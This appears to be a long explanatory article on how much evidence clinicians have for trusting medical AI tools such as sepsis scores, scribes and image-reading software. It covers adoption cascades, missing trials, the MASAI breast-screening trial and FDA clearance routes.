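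A doctor seldom knows whether her hospital tested the tool before adopting it or would have adopted it regardless. If she thinks the two are equally likely, the hospital's decision multiplies the odds that the tool is adequate by about 1.5 and brings the chance to 69%. Adoption is therefore some evidence that the tool is adequate, but it leaves nearly one chance in three that it isn't.

Rejections matter a great deal, and doctors rarely hear about them. A hospital that tests first rejects an adequate tool 10% of the time and an inadequate one 70% of the time, so a rejection divides the odds that the tool is adequate by seven. A doctor who hears about two adoptions but not about a rejection will put the chance that the tool is adequate at 93% when it should be 66%. Vendors publish lists of their customers but have little reason to list the hospitals that tried the product and returned it.

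A cascade could start this way. Suppose the hospital whose test went badly knows about the two earlier adoptions and is willing to adopt any tool that is more likely than not to be adequate. At 66%, it would adopt the tool despite its own test. Anyone who counted that adoption as a third favourable test would be badly misled.

Ten hospitals' tests are near proof that a tool is adequate only if the tests are independent. Suppose the hospitals used the same test protocol, and there is a 10% chance that it has a flaw that lets every tool pass. The chance that the tool is adequate then falls from over 99.99% to about 86%, because a flawed protocol would be the most likely reason for ten hospitals to adopt a bad tool. Hospitals could easily share such a flaw, for instance by using the vendor's test method.

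### What the absence of complaints is worth

A doctor may also reason that if the tool were unsafe, she would have heard about it by now. This reasoning is stronger the more likely she would be to hear about a problem.

Suppose a clinician thinks a tool is 60% likely to be safe, and has heard no complaints about it. If an unsafe tool would produce a complaint that reaches her only 5% of the time, and a safe one never would, she would hear nothing about 95% of unsafe tools. Hearing nothing therefore multiplies the odds that the tool is safe by 1 divided by 0.95, or about 1.05, and raises her estimate to 61%. If an unsafe tool would produce a complaint that reaches her 80% of the time, hearing nothing would multiply the odds by five and raise her estimate to 88%.

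Silence from many hospitals is stronger evidence of safety than silence from one. If each hospital had its own 5% chance of discovering the problem and telling the clinician, silence from 22 of them would be about as strong evidence as one hospital testing the tool and adopting it. Very wide use therefore counts in a tool's favour, but only if each hospital has a separate chance of noticing the problem. If nobody can see the error in ordinary work, silence from 500 hospitals is no better than silence from one. Hospitals used a sepsis model from Epic, an electronic records company, for years before outside tests revealed how poorly it could perform.

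### Why errors go unnoticed

A faulty blood analyser may report a lethal potassium level for a patient who is well enough to eat breakfast. The doctor sends another sample and finds the error. A sepsis score of 20% in the same patient would look plausible even if it were wrong, and running it again on the same data wouldn't reveal the error because the result would be the same.

The score's error is also hard to separate from the doctor's own decision. If the score is low and she decides to wait, her notes record that decision. If the patient then deteriorates, her colleagues will ask why she was slow to recognise sepsis, and the low score may never come up. Even if it does, it may be hard to establish who was at fault. *From scanner to scalpel*, an article on accountable AI in radiology and neurosurgery, notes that responsibility may lie with some combination of clinicians, institutions,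 vendors and developers.

If the sepsis score is high, a clinician gives antibiotics and the patient recovers. The antibiotics may have cured early sepsis, or the patient may never have had it. Blood cultures may not settle the question, because they are often negative even in patients with sepsis. A false alarm can therefore be mistaken for a case in which the tool helped save the patient's life.

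Other errors take a long time to appear. If a program misses a small lung cancer on an X-ray, the patient may return two years later, perhaps to another hospital, where nobody has reason to look up the program's result for the old X-ray. Nobody ever discovers many of the errors. Doctors do further tests on patients a program flags, so they find out about many of its false alarms. But they send home many of the patients it calls normal, and hear about a missed case only if the patient comes back to them.

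Even a large drop in performance is hard for individual doctors to notice. Suppose a sepsis score's sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%. Among 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis, it would miss ten more cases than before. If 20 doctors share those patients, there would be one extra miss for every two doctors. No single doctor could tell this from bad luck, though the hospital could easily detect it by counting missed cases.

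Hospitals could give doctors some of this information. Sagona and colleagues describe a study in which some emergency physicians said they would trust a sepsis warning system more if they heard about cases it had detected and they had initially missed. Doctors would also need to hear about the cases the system missed.

All this makes the 5% figure in the example fairly plausible. For a doctor to hear of a problem, somebody must learn that the output was wrong, connect it with the patient's care, and report it, and the report must reach her. If each step happens half the time, given the ones before it, she will hear of about 6% of problems.

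### When use does support safety

Widespread use is good evidence that a tool is safe if many of the hospitals tested it independently before adopting it. A doctor deciding whether to trust a tool should therefore ask the vendor how many hospitals tested it, how they tested it and how many turned it down. The answers are much better evidence than the number of customers the vendor has.

A long record of use without complaints is also better evidence of safety when failures are easy to see. They were easy to see with the chest X-ray program in Singapore, because a radiologist read every film and the doctors could see when the report disagreed with the program. A scribe's failures are harder to see than that, but easier than a risk score's. A doctor will probably notice a symptom that the draft note invents but may not notice one that it leaves out. Years of use without complaints are therefore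 better evidence for a scribe than for a risk score.

For widespread use to be good evidence that a tool is safe for a doctor's patients, the hospitals using it also need to have patients like hers and use the tool as she does. Federal rules require laboratories to verify that a manufacturer's normal ranges suit their own patients. A doctor on a geriatric ward learns more about a score from one similar ward that tested it than from a hundred hospitals that use it mainly on younger adults.

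Finally, the version in use has to be the one with the good record. A laboratory that modifies a cleared test must establish its performance again, and after a complete change of the chemicals it uses, it must run controls before testing more patients. AI software can change much more easily. *From scanner to scalpel* explains that in the United States, a manufacturer can agree certain future changes with the regulator in advance. The agreement covers how the manufacturer will validate those changes, but a hospital's own test of the old version may not apply to the new one. ADLM warns that hospitals may have little information about vendors' modifications. If hospitals have used a tool for five years but its maker replaced the model last month, the current version has only one month's record.

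## How does trusting a tool because others use it differ from evidence-based practice?

In evidence-based practice, doctors judge a treatment or test by what careful studies found when patients received it. A doctor who trusts an AI tool because others use it relies on other people's decisions instead. The two approaches can lead to the same conclusion if those people had good evidence. But popularity counts for little in evidence-based practice because doctors have often agreed on treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful.

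### What evidence-based practice asks

The Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group, in *Evidence-Based Medicine* (1992), argued that intuition, unsystematic experience and theories about how a disease works do not sufficiently justify a clinical decision, and that doctors should also examine the evidence from clinical research. In 1996, David Sackett and his colleagues defined evidence-based medicine as the "conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in caring for individual patients. *What Is Evidence‐Based Pharmacy?* calls this the most common definition. Sackett and his colleagues also wanted doctors to combine the evidence with their own expertise, because "neither alone is enough".

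Shah and Sachdev (2007), in *Evidence-based medicine*, describe the steps. For the doctor with the sepsis score, they would be:

1. Ask a clear question. Among ward patients like mine, does showing doctors this score reduce deaths, compared with usual care?
2. Search for the best available evidence.
3. Appraise it. Were the studies sound, and how large was the effect?
4. Apply it to the patient, taking account of the setting, the harms and the cost.

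A doctor who trusts the score because others use it is guessing that somebody else took these steps. Even if somebody did, they may have asked a different question. For example, a hospital could have thoroughly tested whether the score runs smoothly in its record system without learning anything about deaths.

Common practice ranks low as evidence because it lacks a comparison. A doctor who prescribes a drug sees how her patients do with it, but not how they would have done without it. If most of them would have recovered anyway, a useless drug will look effective. Many doctors can make the same mistake, so wide use doesn't show that the drug works. Expert opinion based only on experience has the same weakness, since the expert has seen more patients but still has no comparison group. According to *The need for a rationalist turn in evidence‐based medicine*, the founders of evidence-based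 medicine accepted a role for experience and judgement, but thought that relying on these alone could introduce bias.

Other clinicians' use of a tool is usually a weaker reason to trust it than expert opinion. A doctor can ask an expert for reasons, but may not even know who chose the tool.

### The heart drugs that raised the death rate

Doctors learned the value of a comparison partly from a trial of heart drugs. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and these people are more likely to die. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, so it seemed that they would save lives, and doctors often prescribed them (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*).

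The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a trial registry entry, 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. Patients first took a drug openly so that researchers could identify who responded. The researchers then randomly assigned the responders to a drug or a placebo.

In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Pratt and Moye report in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that the early results showed a 3.6-fold increase in deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.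 The researchers later stopped the third drug, moricizine, early too because of excess deaths.

Individual doctors could hardly have noticed the extra deaths, just as they could hardly notice a sepsis score getting worse. At these rates, a doctor with 20 such patients would lose one or two of them in ten months with the drugs, and one or none without. The heart tracings would also show that the drugs were working. The trial included only patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, so the deaths occurred among people whose treatment seemed successful.

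A sepsis score doesn't act on the heart directly, so CAST is a poor guide to how much harm AI might do. But the same mistake is easy to make with AI, because a tool can work as designed and please the doctors who use it without helping patients.

### How often established practices fail

A medical reversal occurs when new evidence shows that an established practice is ineffective or harmful. Vinay Prasad and colleagues looked for reversals in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. According to *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, 27% of the original articles re-examined an established practice, and 40% of those found evidence for a reversal.

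This doesn't mean that 40% of established medicine is wrong, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, not ones like setting broken legs, and journal editors prefer surprising results. Suppose 60 of 1,000 established practices don't work, and researchers test half of those but only 5% of the practices that do work. They would test 30 bad practices and 47 good ones, so 39% of their tests would end in a reversal even though only 6% of practices were bad.

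The share also varies with the field and the method of counting. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers 495 randomised trials of established practices, published in leading cancer journals over ten years. The researchers counted 64 reversals, or about 13%. Most of these had no meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of several trials) to confirm them, so some may be mistaken.

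Still, reversals are common enough that a practice's popularity doesn't show that it works. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* lists 396 of them. Reversals can also be slow to take effect. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014), in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, warn that defenders of an entrenched practice may misinterpret or distort the evidence against it. This is a good reason to test a tool before it spreads.

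### The ladder of evidence for an AI tool

Researchers can test an AI tool at several levels, which form a rough ladder.

| Rung | What researchers learn | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on stored data | Whether the model is right about old cases, usually from the place that built it | Other hospitals have different patients, equipment and ways of recording data |
| External validation | Whether it is right about patients from other places or times | Clinicians may ignore it or already know what it tells them |
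| Effect on decisions | Whether clinicians act differently when they have it | The new decisions may not help patients, and may harm them |
| Effect on patients | Whether patients live longer, feel better or have fewer complications | The result may not hold for other patients or later versions |

The invented sepsis score from earlier shows how a tool can detect most cases of a disease and still help few patients. Among 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis and the score flags 40 of them. Suppose doctors are already treating 30 of those 40. Of the other ten, suppose they act on the flag in five cases, and that earlier treatment prevents death in one such case in ten. The score then saves one life for every 2,000 patients. It also sets off 190 false alarms, some of which will lead to antibiotics that the patient doesn't need. The hospital can't tell from the score's 80% sensitivity whether it does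 more good than harm.

Real tools can also pass some stages of testing without being shown to help patients. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of a system that identified patients with an irregular heartbeat who were at high risk of stroke. Doctors who had the system did not start more patients on blood thinners, so it had little chance of preventing strokes that way. In another trial, predictions of which cancer patients were likely to die led oncologists to have more conversations with patients about serious illness, but that change alone does not show that patients were better off.

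Researchers have practical reasons to choose easier measures. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between outcomes that researchers can clearly attribute to a model and outcomes that matter more, such as death. Many things besides the model affect whether a patient dies. Randomisation balances these on average, but the trial then has to be very large to detect a small effect. Researchers outside AI also choose easier measures. According to *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 18% of diabetes trials had an outcome important to patients as their main measure.

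### How many tools have reached the upper rungs

Randomised trials of clinical AI are rare compared with its use. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 studies of large language models, the technology behind chatbots and scribes, between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and most of the others used simulated cases or exam-style questions. Of the 1,048, only 19 were prospective randomised trials. The review was done with help from a language model, so the counts may be slightly off, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

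For clinical AI more broadly, Han and colleagues found 86 randomised trials published between January 2018 and November 2023. A later review, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, included 54 from 2017 to 2025. The reviews used different criteria, so the smaller number doesn't mean trials became rarer.

A randomised trial isn't necessarily on the top rung either. Han and colleagues sorted their 86 trials by main measure:

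| Main measure | Trials | Trials with a significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic yield or performance, such as detection rate | 46 | 34 |
| Care management, such as time with blood sugar in the target range | 18 | 15 |
| Patients' behaviour and symptoms, such as pain | 15 | 10 |
| Clinical decisions | 7 | 6 |

The main result was favourable in 81% of the trials, counting those that aimed only to show that AI was not much worse. But Han and colleagues think unfavourable trials probably often went unpublished. Most of the trials took place at a single centre, and the median trial had 359 patients. Four research groups ran 24 of the 37 trials in gastroenterology, the best-studied specialty. AI did not reliably save time. Of the 52 trials that measured this, 18 found that AI made work significantly faster and 13 found that it made work significantly slower.

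Trial quality is also a problem. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* cites a review that found a low risk of bias in only about a fifth of 39 randomised trials of AI tools.

### A tool that climbed high: AI in breast screening

The best example of thorough testing is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In the trial, AI software sent some mammograms to one radiologist and others to two, and helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

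The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Screening missed these cancers, so their rate is closer to what matters to patients than accuracy on stored images. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88.

Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction, which is the best single estimate, but chance could easily explain a reduction of that size.

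The evidence is firmer that the software helped radiologists find more cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The software also cut the reading workload by 44%, according to Science Media Centre Spain. A screening programme short of radiologists could reasonably adopt it for the reduced workload alone, since the results were not much worse and may have been better.

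The higher sensitivity should be interpreted with care. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and those women may benefit from earlier treatment. Others may never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which is encouraging because in-situ cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. Longer follow-up would be needed to learn whether fewer women die.

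A breast radiologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also points out that MASAI tested a single AI system and type of mammography machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. A clinic can't rely on the result if it uses the same software to replace radiologists altogether, or if it buys a different product because "AI works in mammography", especially since clinics adopted an earlier generation of computer-aided detection long before a trial like this.

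### What the reporting standards require

Doctors can appraise a study only if its report describes what the researchers did. Three reporting standards for clinical AI correspond roughly to different parts of the ladder.

TRIPOD+AI covers studies that develop or test prediction models, so it applies mainly to the first two rungs. Researchers following it should report where their data came from, who the patients were, how they defined the outcome, how they handled missing data and how well the model performed, including its calibration.

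DECIDE-AI covers the first small studies of a decision-support tool in live care. Researchers should describe how clinicians used the tool, how its advice affected their decisions, what errors and malfunctions occurred, and any changes they made to the tool during the study.

Under CONSORT-AI, reports of randomised trials should give the AI's version, describe how staff handled its inputs and outputs and what skills they needed to use it, and include an analysis of its errors. Without the version, a hospital can't tell whether the product on sale is the one tested in the trial.

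A study can follow these reporting standards fully even if the tool it tests is useless, because they set no minimum for performance. But a report that omits the items they list is hard to appraise, and many reports do omit them. Of the 63 trials that Han and colleagues found from 2021 onwards, only 12 cited CONSORT-AI. An earlier review of 41 trials, which Harvard AIM's *AI in randomized clinical trials* summarises, found none that followed all of the CONSORT-AI recommendations.

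### Does clinical AI need trials?

In *Physicians must lead the vetting of AI* (2025), cardiologist Saurabh Gupta thinks AI should meet the same standards of evidence as a drug or device. Gupta compares AI with a stent, which goes through bench tests, animal trials and human studies before it reaches a patient's artery. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI's neglect of treatment outcomes, similarly argues that real outcomes should come first. There are several objections to this view.

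One objection is that doctors themselves follow guidelines and rarely read trials, so it seems unfair to criticise them for trusting a tool their hospital chose. Nobody could read everything anyway. *Evidence based medicine*, a 1995 editorial introducing the journal of the same name, estimated that keeping up with just adult internal medicine would take about 17 articles a day. The journal was meant to help by identifying the information doctors needed.

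Evidence-based practice also involves a lot of trust in other people, but a good guideline lists its authors, the studies they relied on and the strength of the evidence. A doctor who doubts a recommendation can look up the reasons for it, and so can her critics. A score that appears in the record without explanation provides none of this information. If the hospital published a page on who had tested the score, on which patients and with what results, trusting the hospital would be much like following a guideline.

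Evidence-based practice means using the best available evidence, which depends on the question, so a trial isn't always necessary. Han and colleagues suggest that for the accuracy of software that reads still images, it may be better to compare readings of the same patients with and without AI, which removes differences between patients. An AI scribe whose notes the doctor checks probably doesn't need a trial with deaths as its outcome, but a score that leads doctors to withhold antibiotics might. Some also object that AI shouldn't face a higher bar because much of medicine lacks trials, but the gap may be smaller than people suppose. In *Evidence based medicine: what it is and what it isn't* (1996), Sackett and colleagues cited audits in which some hospital teams gave the vast majority of their patients evidence-based care.

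AI is also easier to test in a trial than many treatments. A hospital can switch software on for some wards and not others, and its records already contain many of the outcomes. One trial in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* covered 288,832 clinical interactions. When an operation hasn't been tested in a trial, it is often because a trial would be very difficult, but that is a weaker excuse for not testing software.

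The objection that AI changes faster than trials can run is harder to answer. The MASAI trial enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its results on interval cancers were published in January 2026. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the trial tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara. By the time a trial like this ends, hospitals may be buying a later version.

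However, some of MASAI's findings don't depend on the software version, such as whether a single radiologist can safely read the mammograms that the software rates as low-risk. The maker can compare a new version with the old one on the same stored images, and repeat the trial only if the two differ substantially or clinicians start to use the tool in a new way. This comparison can miss important differences, because two versions can be equally accurate overall but miss different cancers. It also works poorly for a chatbot that changes continuously and answers almost any question. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judge the evidence on clinicians working with language models to be highly uncertain, but still recommend trials at several centres within real clinical work.

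Rapid change weakens the inference from use at least as much, since a tool may have earned its popularity with an earlier version.

If a tool works, people die who could have been saved while it is delayed. This is a serious objection to holding a tool back while nobody studies it, but a hospital can often study a tool as it introduces it. Suppose a tool has a 70% chance of saving ten lives a year across a group of hospitals and a 30% chance of causing ten extra deaths. If the group installs it everywhere, it saves four lives a year on average. If the group installs it in a randomly chosen half of its hospitals for the first year, it saves two lives on average. But if the comparison shows whether the tool works, the group can then use it everywhere or drop it, which saves seven lives a year on average. After two years, the group would have saved nine lives on average with the trial and eight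 with immediate adoption.

A year may not be long enough to find out, especially if deaths are rare. A three-year trial would not break even until the end of the fifth year, and by then the group might have replaced the tool. The case for a trial is therefore strongest when the tool could plausibly do harm, the trial would give an answer fairly quickly, and the hospitals expect to keep using the tool for years.

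## What has actually been checked before AI reaches clinicians?

Hardly any AI tools are tested in a trial as thorough as MASAI before doctors start using them. The rest get less thorough checks, which depend mostly on the kind of tool. In the United States, the FDA reviews image-reading software before companies may sell it, but it does not appear to have authorised any scribe or chatbot built on generative AI. Only some risk scores need FDA review. A doctor may use all of these tools in one morning without knowing which ones a regulator has reviewed.

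| Kind of tool | Who checks it before use in the US | What they check | What the hospital still needs to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-reading software | FDA, using the maker's evidence | Whether it is about as safe and effective as a device already on sale | Whether it works with the hospital's own scanners, patients and staff |
| Risk scores supplied with the electronic record | FDA in some cases, only the vendor in others | The same as above if FDA reviews it; otherwise whatever the vendor chooses | How accurate the score is on its own patients, and which threshold suits them |
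| Note-drafting software (scribes) | Usually only the vendor | Whatever the vendor chooses | How often the notes invent or omit something |
| Clinical chatbots | Usually only the vendor | Whatever the vendor chooses | Whether the answers are right for the questions its clinicians ask |
| Models the hospital built or altered | The hospital | Whatever the hospital chooses | Everything |

Unlike laboratories adopting a new test system, American hospitals have no general federal duty to verify an AI tool before using it, so the work in the last column is largely voluntary.

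### Clearance by similarity to an earlier device

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI devices it has authorised. In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, Mesko counted 1,614 in September 2026, including 1,230 in radiology. The true number is probably higher, because the FDA adds a device only after publishing a summary of its decision, according to its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*.

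About 96% of these devices (1,553) reached the market through a route called 510(k), which requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that FDA compares the two devices' intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, which 40 AI devices have done. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must supply clinical evidence. Only 21 AI devices have taken that route.

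Suppose a company wants to sell a program that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It names a similar program that the FDA has already cleared and shows that the two have the same purpose. It runs its program on stored X-rays that radiologists have labelled and reports the results. If the results are good enough, the FDA can clear the program before any doctor has used it to care for a patient.

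This is a sensible way to handle a small improvement to a proven device. But Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) warn in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* that FDA may have cleared the predicate without rigorous clinical testing too, so that small risks add up over several generations. For example, if each new program could be two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% in five generations. FDA has no such fixed allowance, and its reviewers may object to poor performance regardless of how the predicate performed, but equivalence alone doesn't show that a device performs well.

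Lin and colleagues note that a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) can be traced back through their predicates to devices that did not use AI. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) report in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that FDA's rules also allow a maker to use a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate.

Clearance still provides meaningful protection. Makers of cleared devices must follow FDA's rules on manufacturing quality and report adverse events. They generally need FDA's agreement before making significant changes, either through a new submission or a plan agreed in advance. These protections could shrink, however. The Congressional Research Service mentions that FDA had been considering letting several types of AI radiology device go on sale without a 510(k) review.

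### How much evidence cleared devices have

A doctor who learns that FDA has cleared a program may assume that somebody tested it on patients. Windecker and colleagues checked how often this was true by reading the public documents for all 903 AI devices that FDA had listed by August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%), stated that there had been no such study for 218 (24%), and did not mention one either way for 180 (20%). The doctor would therefore be right for between 56% and 76% of devices, depending on how many of those 180 had a study that the documents left out.

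Even a clinical performance study may be less than a clinician imagines, because it can consist of running the software on old scans. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective but not randomised, and 12 were randomised trials. The documents did not give the design of the other 259. Only 53 of the 903 devices, or about 6%, clearly had a study that followed patients forward in time.

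*FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* gives similar figures for one specialty. About 23% of devices had no reported clinical testing and relied on their similarity to a predicate device, 69% had a retrospective analysis, and 9% had a formal clinical trial.

The studies also tend to be small. Lin and colleagues examined the summaries of 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. The median sample size was 300 among the summaries that reported one. If 30 of those 300 people had the disease and the software detected 27 of them, its sensitivity would be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 73% to 98%. A hospital could not tell from this result whether the software would miss one case in 50 or one in four.

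Most summaries lacked the figures a doctor would need to work out what a flag means for her patient. Only 24% gave the software's sensitivity and 6% its positive predictive value. Fewer than 5% described the demographics of the people in the study, so a hospital with many older or Black patients usually couldn't check whether the maker had tested the software on people like them.

Reporting has improved in some ways. Among devices cleared since 2021, 19% had an assessment of bias between demographic groups, compared with 3% of earlier ones. But the share reporting the results of a safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%.

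Evidence that a device improves patients' health is much rarer. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered trials of every AI device that FDA had authorised by early December 2025. They linked 34 devices to a trial. Only three of these devices had a trial whose main measure matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

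This is less certain than the title suggests. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials by following links in FDA's summaries, so they would have missed any trial without such a link. For instance, a trial that academics ran after FDA cleared a product would probably not appear in the maker's original summary. The count of three radiology devices with trials, out of 1,059, is therefore probably too low. Lin and colleagues also found only three devices with data on patient outcomes, although they used a looser definition that included vital signs. Their search covered what FDA's summaries reported, so it too could miss later trials. Both studies are better evidence of what makers had shown by clearance than of what researchers have learned since.

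FDA may also know more than it publishes. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of published evidence does not prove that FDA's oversight is poor. But hospitals can't evaluate unpublished evidence, so they have to trust FDA's conclusion. For most devices, FDA has concluded only that the device is substantially equivalent to another one.

### Recalls of AI devices

If clearance lets weak products through, some of them should later be recalled. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general.

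The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices, and one device could have many recalls. Only about 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year.

Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after allowing for the year of clearance, the specialty and the type of company. Many recalls have little to do with whether an algorithm is accurate, however, so validation would not necessarily have prevented them. Lin and colleagues list examples such as a faulty locking mechanism that stopped a scanner from working, lubricating grease that left marks on images of the head, and software that could bring up a different patient's scan for comparison. One recall did concern low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis, a fault that a good validation study might have caught.

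Hardware could explain much of the association between recalls and the lack of a reported clinical study. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found recalls for 12% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2% of software-only devices. A scanner with AI has many more parts that can break than software alone. If scanner makers are less likely to report a clinical study of the AI, devices without studies will have more recalls even if the studies make no difference. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware.

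Ren and colleagues found that, before adjustment, 7.8% of devices without a clinical study had been recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for hardware and other features, devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with a slightly lower rate or with one more than three times as high. Validation may well prevent recalls, but these studies don't establish that it does.

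A lack of recalls is also weak evidence that software is accurate, because a program that misses too many cancers is much harder for clinicians to notice than a scanner that won't start.

### Software that FDA does not review

Some decision-support software does not count as a medical device at all. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and FDA explains how it interprets the law in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It issued the current guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. Software must meet four conditions to be exempt, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) sets out:

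1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as details from the patient's record.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

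Image-reading software doesn't meet the first condition, so it needs FDA review. Drug interaction checks, tools that match patients to guidelines and long-term risk calculators can be exempt, according to DocNotes (2026), a medical blog. Software that detects sepsis or stroke from real-time data is not exempt.

The new guidance widens the exemption in practice. Under the 2022 version, FDA treated software that gave only one recommendation as a device, because it did not leave the clinician a choice. FDA now intends not to enforce its rules against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate", a phrase it has not defined. For example, a program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test would not need FDA's oversight, but one that predicts such an event within the next 24 hours still would.

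Lawyers disagree about how FDA will treat software for urgent decisions more generally. Arnold & Porter read the January guidance as dropping the rule that software for time-critical decisions can never be exempt. The National Law Review notes that at least one passage still excludes such software from the exemption, possibly by mistake, and that FDA now plans to consider urgency and automation under the fourth condition. A vendor that wants to avoid review could therefore find some support in the guidance for claiming an exemption.

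The doctor's sepsis score looks like a device under FDA's examples if it runs on live data. But the developer first has to decide whether its software is a device, which the Congressional Research Service notes can be difficult. The score may therefore not have FDA clearance, even if the guidance suggests it needs it. Her hospital can ask the vendor for the FDA submission number and look it up.

The fourth condition matters most. Congress exempted this software partly because a clinician can check its advice, as she can look up a drug interaction in a reference book. That is a good reason not to make FDA review every electronic checklist, but a much weaker reason to exempt a model that combines dozens of measurements into a single number. Developers have struggled with the condition too. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the disclosures in the 2022 guidance virtually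 impossible to meet, and says it was unclear how developers could explain their software without revealing proprietary information. FDA now advises them to put the most relevant information first and avoid overwhelming the clinician.

Even if clinicians can review the advice, the exemption is risky if they don't realise they are supposed to. The law exempts the software from FDA regulation because the clinician is expected to examine the basis for its advice. But the clinician may accept the advice because she thinks FDA, or somebody else, has already examined the software. If the hospital has not tested it either, the vendor may be the only one who has.

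### Scribes, chatbots and models built in-house

The Cures Act also excludes software that serves as an electronic patient record or gives administrative support. A scribe that only drafts notes appears to qualify for this exclusion. If it starts suggesting diagnoses, it would have to meet the four conditions or go through FDA. The line between drafting notes and suggesting diagnoses is blurry. Arnold & Porter describe one of FDA's new examples, a program that summarises a radiologist's findings and adds a specific diagnostic recommendation. FDA may choose not to regulate it as long as a professional reviews, revises and finalises the text. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* suggests examples like this could affect the growing use of language models for summaries.

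According to Mesko, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI as of September 2026. Yet most American hospitals were already using generative AI in 2025. Much of this software is for notes and paperwork, so the hospitals were not necessarily breaking the law. But a doctor who assumes the FDA has approved the hospital's scribe or chatbot is almost certainly wrong.

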